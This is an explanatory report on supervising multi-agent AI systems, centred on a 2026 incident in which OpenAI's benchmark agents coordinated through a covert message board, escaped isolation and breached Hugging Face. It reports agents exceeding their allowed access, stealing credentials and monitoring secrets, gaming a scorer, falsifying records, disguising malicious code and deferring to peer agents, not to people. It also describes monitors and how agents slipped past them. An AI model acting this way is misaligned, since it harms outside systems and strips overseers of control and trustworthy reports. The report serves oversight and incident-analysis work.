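# Keeping humans in the loop of multi-agent AI systems

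## What supervising many AI agents requires

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task, pass work to one another and act on computer systems. Programmers use such systems to write software, and at least one large insurer uses one for simple claims. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) broadly defines human oversight as supervision by at least one person who usually has the authority to influence what the system does or what comes of it. An organisation can grant that authority in a job description, but the person also has to understand the system soon enough to change the result. This is harder, because the agents often act faster than a person can follow, sometimes work in parallel, and build on one another's output.

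### From one agent to several

An AI agent is a language model inside software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task. The surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as searching a database or sending an email. The result goes back to the model as input, and the loop starts again. "Plan" here means text that would count as a plan if a person had written it, and using the word doesn't imply that the model has human-like understanding or intent.

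An ordinary program follows instructions written in advance, which someone else can read before the program runs. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The agent decides its steps as it works, so nobody can inspect them beforehand.

A supervisor can inspect the transcript, the stored record of one agent's run, which includes its messages, tool calls and chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts). Reid and colleagues count the chain of thought among the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, but warn that it may not match the strategy the model acts on, even though it reads like an explanation. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, rate it much lower, as often inaccurate or incomplete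 in ways that are hard to detect. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Passi and Singh use "chain of thought" to mean an account the model gives of its steps afterward, which is weaker evidence than text it reasoned through along the way. A supervisor should treat both kinds of text as clues to why an agent acted, not as proof.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions or messages affect another's work. In a common design, an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. An agent may start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. A handoff is any transfer of a task, message or result between agents, either in free text or in a form with fixed fields. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, when one writes to a shared file and another reads it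 later.

Industry representatives told Reid and colleagues that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents in parallel. Other systems that chained several agents often ran only one at a time.

### A claim for spoiled food

In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia in which seven AI agents work on a claim before a claims professional decides on payment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the system using the example of a storm that cuts the power to a house in Adelaide for 20 hours, spoiling 250 Australian dollars' worth of food. Allianz says less than five minutes pass between the customer's filing and the final human review.

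Four agents are enough to show the problem of oversight. An orchestrator receives the claim and opens a file. A coverage agent reads the customer's policy and enters in the file that it covers food lost in storm outages. A weather agent checks the records and enters that a storm hit Adelaide that day. A payout agent reads both entries and proposes 250 dollars, and the orchestrator sends a summary to a human claims handler. (This smaller system and the faults in it below are hypothetical.)

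Passi and Singh identify four points at which a person can review an agent's work or step in: before handing over the task, when the agent has a plan, during execution, and when the output is ready. The table applies these points to the claim and adds a fifth, after payment.

| Moment | What a person could look at | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any claim arrives | The kinds of claim the system accepts; the files and tools each agent can reach | Cap the amount; keep payment tools away from all four agents |
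| When the orchestrator has split the task | The list of checks, and which agent has which | Add a missing check |
| While the agents work | New entries in the file and the sources behind them | Correct an entry; pause the claim |
| When the summary arrives | The proposed payment and the grounds for it | Refuse it, or ask for evidence |
| After payment | Four transcripts and the history of the file | Ask for the money back; change the system for later claims |

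Further down the table, a person can see more but change less. The middle row is mostly theoretical in a process that takes five minutes, so in practice the handler first sees the claim in the summary, which an audit agent writes in Allianz's system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see into the loop independently, and a handler who reads only the audit agent's text can't.

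### In command, in the loop, on the loop

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three arrangements for human oversight, and they make quite different demands on people.

A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, sets its objectives and limits, and judges its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls nearly the same role "over the loop". One person can do this for a very large system, but harm to individuals is discovered late. If the agents wrongly refuse one claim in two hundred, a manager who reads monthly totals may never notice.

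A human in the loop, such as the claims handler, takes part in the decision itself, for instance by approving an action before it happens. This arrangement requires the most from a person per decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says that approving an agent's steps involves judging each one as an expert in the task would, guarding against unintended outcomes, following a plan with many stages, and keeping in mind the agent's goals, current state and past actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that approval turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. In a long task with many actions, nobody can approve every one.

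A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. This requires staying vigilant, though vigilance fades over time. It also requires some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts Baum and Laux's view that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind, not just in strictness. The process can't produce an output without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside it and can prevent, modify or override what it produces. On their view, only the person on the loop does oversight proper. A claims handler whose approval completes every payment, for example, is a stage in producing payments, and somebody else still has to notice if the handler approves everything.

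Some organisations use more than one of these arrangements. Allianz states that payout decisions in its Australian system are never automated. In its German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, and customers can always reach a human contact. Escalation (passing a decision or warning to a person or to someone with more authority) in the German case therefore depends partly on whether the customer complains.

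### Four questions for any overseer

Describing a person's position in the system does not show whether they can do anything from that position. Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. These components can be phrased as questions and applied to each case in the following sections.

1. What did the overseers know about the system? Knowledge covers its capabilities, its limits, its controls and the ways it tends to fail.
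2. What could they see? Observation means seeing and interpreting the intermediate steps, assumptions, retrieved information and tool use as well as the final output.
3. What could they change? Control includes restricting an agent's tools and data, requiring confirmation for certain actions and forbidding some courses of action altogether.
4. Could they act in time? Intervention means pausing, redirecting, correcting, rolling back or shutting down the agents before errors compound.

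The fourth depends on the other three. Suppose the weather agent checks for storms by city, though the power may have failed in only some streets. Every handler can refuse a claim, but one who doesn't know about this problem has no reason to look at the address. One who knows about it but sees only the words "storm confirmed" can't tell which claims it affects. One who sees the problem but can only approve or refuse single claims can't correct the weather agent, which will keep making the same entry.

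Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They say this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their evidence comes from a narrow setting, and the framework doesn't measure how much each component contributes. It works best as a checklist for identifying missing components.

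Intervening in time is also difficult in a system of agents. Reid and colleagues point out that sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not always work, since some actions are irreversible. Better agents still need supervision, and Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because the people watching it grow complacent.

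### Why many agents are harder to supervise than one

The most obvious difficulty is volume, because each added agent brings its own actions and its messages to and from the others. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. The volume also depends heavily on how the agents are connected. If all messages go through an orchestrator, four agents, including the orchestrator, have three links between them. If any agent can write to any other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four agents and 4,950 for a hundred.

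The reasoning behind a decision is also split across several records. In the claims example, the coverage agent's transcript shows how that agent read the policy, and the weather agent's transcript covers the storm. Neither shows why the customer received 250 dollars, so someone has to piece that together from four transcripts and the shared file. This makes it difficult to attribute an outcome, that is, to find which agent and step caused it and which person or body is accountable for it.

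A group of agents can also behave in ways that no single agent does. Suppose the four agents share one file for all claims from the same storm, to save repeated searches. The payout agent records the first paid claim as a confirmed outage in that customer's street. The next day a neighbour files a claim, and the weather agent cites that entry as evidence that the power failed there. The system pays, and the file now holds two confirmations. By the fiftieth claim, it holds many confirmations of an outage that nobody has checked with the electricity company. Each agent used its input reasonably and would probably pass a test on its own. The fault arises because the agents reuse each other's conclusions as evidence, which is why Reid and colleagues want organisations to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

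### Saturation and illegibility

Oversight can fail even when a responsible supervisor is at the desk, and Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The first is oversight saturation, in which agents produce more work than reviewers can examine properly. If 600 claims arrive on the day after the storm and one handler works for eight hours, each claim gets 48 seconds. Approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests for approval, can then set in, along with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Saturation is easy to miss because it can last a long time before a bad claim comes through.

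Oversight illegibility occurs when a system records its actions but a person cannot work out what the system as a whole did or why. The circular evidence in the storm file is an example. Every entry is present and readable, but a person can see the circularity only by tracing the entries back across fifty claims.

Suppose the insurer deals with saturation by hiring nine more handlers, so that each claim gets eight minutes. A handler opens the neighbour's claim, finds a valid policy, a storm on the right day and several confirmed outages in the same street, and approves it. The extra time doesn't expose the fault, because the handler spends it reading one claim more carefully and the fault isn't in any one claim.

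Suppose instead that the insurer addresses illegibility. It keeps its single handler and buys a display that traces every entry to its source, so the handler can see within two minutes that no source supports the outages. At two minutes each, 600 claims would take 20 hours to review, and the handler has eight. The handler could now understand any individual claim but would not have time to review them all.

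The remedies overlap somewhat, since tools that search and summarise transcripts both save time and make the record clearer. Another remedy is to review only some of the work. Foster treats supervision at scale as the allocation of scarce attention, with rules for which cases should go to a person. But if the insurer sent the handler only the claims with thin evidence, the handler would see none of the neighbours' claims, which are the best documented in the queue.

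## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: warnings that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI staff had come across parts of the behaviour behind the attack three times in the preceding weeks, and each time the agents either carried on or resumed work within days. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research.

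The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must exploit it to obtain a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure everything its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that keep its products from doing such work. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer without direct internet access, and intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

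The sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could install software. Agents began to leave notes there that other agents found, so many separate tests turned into a multi-agent system that nobody had designed or was in charge of. The agents also got past several technical barriers between them and the outside world. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

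### The warnings in order

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team | OpenAI reports no stop, and doesn't say whether the team could order one |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Advised that the run didn't have to stop |
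| 5 July | The shared service had crashed the night before under the agents' traffic | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | Staff knew of the breach but not of OpenAI's part in it | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
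| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders linked their agents to the breach | Responders, then senior management | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym altogether; went public on 21 July |

### What the staff understood

The team that noticed the agents in May saw both parts of the problem, the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom it told. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary of the findings, that the leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't know about the message board. Either the team told no one else what it had seen, or the importance of the observation was lost as it was passed up to the leaders.

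On 27 June, people received the alert, investigated it, and correctly traced the scanning to agents that were using a message board and moving through the network. They then advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI does not say why. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so traffic that looks like hacking can look like a normal part of the test. The responders also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before. OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

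The on-call security responders may also have been the wrong people to decide. They are trained to check whether an intruder is in the network, but OpenAI now says that judging whether a model has started to pursue something other than its task can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training. The word "advised" also leaves it unclear who had the final say. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity in such cases.

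The response on 5 July was much tougher. Responders took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had found, while OpenAI paused some evaluations. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board. The new evaluation runs started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had another board. The responders had repaired the service, but their leaders did not know that agents in separate tests had been communicating through it, so they had no reason to ask whether the next batch would do the same.

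There was good reason to expect that it would, because wiping a board does not remove a habit the model has learned. The research model had been in training during the weeks when the earlier board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over the run.

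The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched between 7 and 11 July. Stopping the June run would not in itself have stopped them, but it could have given OpenAI time to find out why the agents were in contact before it launched tens of thousands more. Press coverage has tended to treat the early signals as missed chances to prevent the breach, as in The Next Web's headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made the weaker claim that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

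### Five days without an alarm

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, more than six a minute. A person reading along would have fallen behind on the first evening. But the board went unnoticed because nobody was looking at it, not because there was too much to read. Anyone who had read a single message would have learned that supposedly isolated agents were in contact.

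Most of the agents' effort on the board went into fooling an automated scorer, an odd aim that was hard to guess from outside. According to METR, within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't include the check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first night. OpenAI says the whole campaign didn't improve their scores.

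No overseer at OpenAI ended the attack. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face, the company under attack, shut out the rest on 13 July, though it had no authority over the agents and didn't know whose they were. By then agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

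OpenAI learned of its role a week after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. The details support her conclusion. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the alert of 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which the technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the breach. Responders followed that alert, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and compared findings with Hugging Face. If the agents had not been active inside OpenAI's network that weekend, the company might have taken even longer to learn of its role.

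The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but monitoring is a weak safeguard if the agents can get into the monitoring tool.

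OpenAI took longer to stop the agents than to decide to stop them. It had shut down all known work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent but apparently lacked a complete list of what was running.

All three alerts came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The last arrived at five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The first successful intrusion at Hugging Face came at 21:38 on a Friday, San Francisco time. Agents keep working through nights and weekends. An on-call rota exists for such hours, and OpenAI doesn't say that staffing played any part.

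### Tasks without an exit

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR cites an ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, because its models had at some point given correct answers to the other 78% of tasks. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it. If so, some tasks counted as solved may not have been solvable in the intended way, and a good score was weaker evidence of hacking skill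 than it seemed.

An agent that can't solve its task can give up, ask for help or look for a way around the rules. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Some had budgets that let them run for days. Broken tasks had led to the same behaviour in training. In May, OpenAI had unintentionally given agents tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach, and the first message on the original board was a request for one of those files.

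When agents needed help, they asked each other. The main board in July began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none went through with it. An AI model did the searching, so the count is approximate. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to do it: "We can notify? No user." A few raised the matter on the board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

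Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, so they did not lack information about what was allowed. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The board had provided both a reason to continue and what looked like permission.

If the agents had been able to report a task as impossible, they would have been under less of this pressure, and OpenAI's staff would have learned which parts of the benchmark needed checking. However, if reporting is easy, an agent may also do it for tasks that are only hard, and OpenAI values persistence because complex problems require it. OpenAI's summary lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a main driver of the incident. Yet the plan of action in its technical report provides for warnings from automated monitors and employees, but no way for an agent to contact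 a person.

### Turning reasoning text into an alarm

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that watches networks and accounts. Such a tool can register that something is scanning a network, but not what the scan is for. An agent's chain of thought often contains the purpose in plain words, and OpenAI's main remedy is to use it as an alarm. The process has four steps:

1. While an agent works, software stores its reasoning along with its tool calls.
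2. A monitor, typically another language model, goes through this record for signs of trouble, such as deception, cheating, attempts to get around security controls, or the removal of data.
3. When the monitor flags something, a connected system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to send the notice within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
4. The people who get the page can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

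One agent in the attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A monitor would have to infer little from a sentence like that. Conditions for such monitoring were unusually good in this incident. OpenAI found that the models reasoned very openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. METR found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed to have no interest in disguising their reasoning. Future models may be less open or may disguise their reasoning, which may also be harder to read.

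OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring before the incident, mainly on agents that write code for its own staff, but had monitored training and evaluation runs less closely. It had also deliberately left its product safeguards off during ExploitGym, because refusals would have prevented the test from measuring how well the model could hack. OpenAI could still have monitored the test without affecting the measurement, because a monitor that only notifies staff doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

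The technical report adds that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have made a large difference. In Codex, its coding product, a second model can review actions that need special permissions and block them or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. With the instructions and surrounding software that Codex uses, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its former level. OpenAI calls these tests preliminary. They are mostly reassuring about its customers' agents, but they also mean that OpenAI ran its most dangerous experiments with less supervision than its ordinary products have.

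### Would the new monitor have been enough?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timing is believable. Agents began posting on the new board at about 16:00 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face server some 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. To give a day's notice, the monitor would have had to flag one of many openly worded transcripts within about a day and a half.

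The evidence for the claim is thin, however, because OpenAI made it after the fact, knowing what to look for. Its summary says that, for the review of past runs, it improved the monitor specifically to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the monitor now in use has the same improvements, its success here is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of behaviour, which the next group of agents may show.

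OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly alerts staff to one agent in a thousand. Those 20 false alarms would take ten hours to check at half an hour each. A responder who has just dismissed 19 of them is also poorly placed to judge the next alert.

No one outside the company has confirmed the claim either. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, and METR did not see the technical report before publication.

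Even if the monitor works exactly as OpenAI says, it can only alert people. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks before the attack, and they understood much of it. A day's warning would have been ample if staff had responded as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping runs within six hours, but no amount of warning would have helped if they responded as they did on 27 June.

The 30-minute rule is therefore more important than the monitor. It requires the teams to have sufficient reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. The responders in June had established that the activity was real, so the rule as written would have required them to pause the run. But the rule applies only after a page has gone out, and only the most severe alerts trigger one. Somebody would first have had to classify network scanning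 by agents in a hacking test as that severe. The term "false positive" is also loose enough that a tired responder could apply it to an accurate alert about activity that looks like what the test was meant to produce.

### What OpenAI has changed

The measures below are those in the technical report that affect what staff can see and how quickly they can act. Several were still plans when OpenAI published the report.

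| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and evaluation | In use for frontier models; OpenAI aims to cover every workload with tools | 8–13 July, when nobody was watching the agents |
| Pause unless the teams rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | An expectation placed on staff | 27 June |
| Automatic stop when nobody answers a page | In development | Nights and weekends |
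| A tool to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | In development | 19–29 July, when OpenAI was still finding versions of the model to shut down |
| Set triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents | In development | Late May, when one team saw the board |
| Named teams and clear decision rights for each incident | Planned | 27 June and 5 July |

The escalation triggers address the earliest failure in the case. In May and June, staff who noticed the message board had to decide for themselves whether it mattered and whom to tell. If the rules list contact between isolated agents as a reason to escalate, an observer can report it without understanding what it means. But the list can only include behaviour that somebody has thought of, and few people would have thought of a message board before this summer.

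The automatic stop is the only measure in the table that can take effect without a person's judgement. It will sometimes stop a legitimate experiment while the person on call is asleep, and a company that loses enough work this way will be tempted to raise the threshold. OpenAI has said only that staff will have "a short period of time" to respond before the stop takes effect.

OpenAI has also narrowed what agents can reach, with stricter network limits and stronger isolation for risky workloads. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI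 telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also pointed to the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the measures. Outside authorities have less control over them. The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that the duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the model behind most of the attack.

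## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had shut down the agents but still had their records, so investigators only had to explain the attack rather than stop it. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is therefore a good test of whether people can understand a large multi-agent system from the records it leaves. The investigators had better conditions than most supervisors can hope for, because they could read the agents' raw chains of thought, question OpenAI's researchers and use an AI model to help with the reading.

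Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

### Missing transcripts

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, each time because they had found gaps in what they knew. The table's last column gives the rate at which they could run text through OpenAI's models. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, about three-quarters of an English word.

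| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000; all 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion that it already knew to look for, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. By then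 the investigators had submitted two versions of their report, both with warnings that the data might be incomplete.

On 3 August, METR had proposed a broader set of records but left the choice to OpenAI, which preferred to go ahead with the existing ones because collecting more would take time. After its own test confirmed the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected transcripts that came from ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July and contained the address of the main message board. An outsider can judge a simple rule like this much more easily than a company's choice of relevant files.

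### From fragments to a sequence of events

The investigators first had to rebuild the messages. Agents wrote on the board by creating folders with text as their names. The names had a length limit, so agents cut longer files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Software grouped the pieces by their labels, put them in numerical order, joined them and checked whether the result was a valid file. More than a million of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of 5,855 files, and the software fully decoded 4,489 of those files. About 63,000 entries were ordinary messages.

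The next step was to match messages to the agents that had written and read them. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense to anyone who didn't know what the writer had been doing. AI agents searched the transcripts for the action that created each message, and for other agents that later read it and changed what they were doing.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the rest. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. If the steps in between took equally long, step 120 happened at 10:10.

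To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without them. Even modest errors can matter when working out which agent started something. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose method spread across the board, and METR can't tell whether the other agents overlooked these earlier falsifications or the estimated times are wrong.

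The investigators repeated the coverage test on the larger set of transcripts, with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not explain the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly generous, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a dataset that lacks about 5% of the activity. The transcripts also have gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers were sometimes reset, so METR puts the share of activity it could read at a bit over 90%.

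This test can't reveal an agent that never posted on the main board, because it sampled only messages from there. Agents also used smaller boards and passed files through outside services. METR searched its transcripts for such contacts and concluded that they were a small minority. But nearly all of those transcripts came from agents that had used the main board, so the search would probably have missed a group that communicated only elsewhere.

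### Sixty-five years of reading

METR says the transcripts were "often many millions of tokens" long. OpenAI withheld the exact lengths, so any estimate of the reading load needs an assumption. At an average of 2 million tokens:

1. 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens.
2. At 0.75 words per token, that is 1.95 billion words.
3. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours.
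4. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 65 years.

Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would complete 180 hours of reading, or about 0.14% of the total. If the average were only 1 million tokens, the job would still take more than 32 years. The rate of 250 words a minute is for ordinary prose, but these transcripts are full of code and clipped, half-finished sentences.

At the limit OpenAI set for the first visit, a language model would need at least 65 minutes to process the same 2.6 billion tokens. At the final limit, it would need at least six and a half minutes. The investigators eventually went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, which would have taken at least 13 hours at the first limit and 78 minutes at the last. So OpenAI's decision about computing capacity also affected how many questions outsiders could ask in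 a two-day visit.

### AI agents as readers

For each of the twelve searches, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts in sections and listed passages that showed the behaviour being searched for, explaining each one and rating its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others, followed up on some of them, and wrote a report. These analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. The investigators read reports, checked some of the quoted passages and read parts of the transcripts themselves.

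The investigators were supervising one multi-agent system to understand another, and they soon had more output than they could review. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, covering large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks, the investigators say they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. They could not open the transcripts after leaving OpenAI's premises, so they could not confirm some of the episodes they later added to the report.

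The AI analysts also made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had labelled it as harmless diagnostics. The AI analyst describing this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Having a second AI analyst review the case was of little use, because it had the same bias. It suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too serious, since the agent had obtained approval from the board. That approval came from other agents on the same unauthorised board.

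GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR also worries that reading about so much cooperation between agents could have made the model more inclined to side with them. A model from another developer would have been a natural cross-check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts.

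These weaknesses affect findings that something was rare much more than findings that it happened. If an AI analyst reports that an agent recognised the attack as out of scope, a person can look up the quotation, but no quotation can show that agents almost never tried to deceive humans. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified records completely. A later search aimed at tampering found 96 affected transcripts but still missed known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. A report of "very few cases" may therefore partly reflect what the analyst overlooked. Investigators could measure this by including transcripts whose contents they already know and counting how many of the known cases the analyst finds.

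METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The amount of material supports this, since a few more weeks would not have made 65 years of reading feasible. METR also concedes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. More time would still have helped, because the investigators could have checked more of what the AI analysts wrote.

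### What the records could explain

Despite these problems, the investigators could describe the group's organisation in some detail. They found that one agent had become an orchestrator after the agent that started the board handed over its work. The orchestrator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods, and other agents divided up the work further. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received a task that traced back to the orchestrator. Someone has to connect messages across many transcripts to see this, because each agent's record shows only the tasks it received or passed on.

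The orchestrator also shows how easy the messages are to misread. Its name began with "PHASEONE", like its predecessor's. The investigators had worked with the messages on two visits, but until their third they thought the word referred to a phase of a project rather than a central agent.

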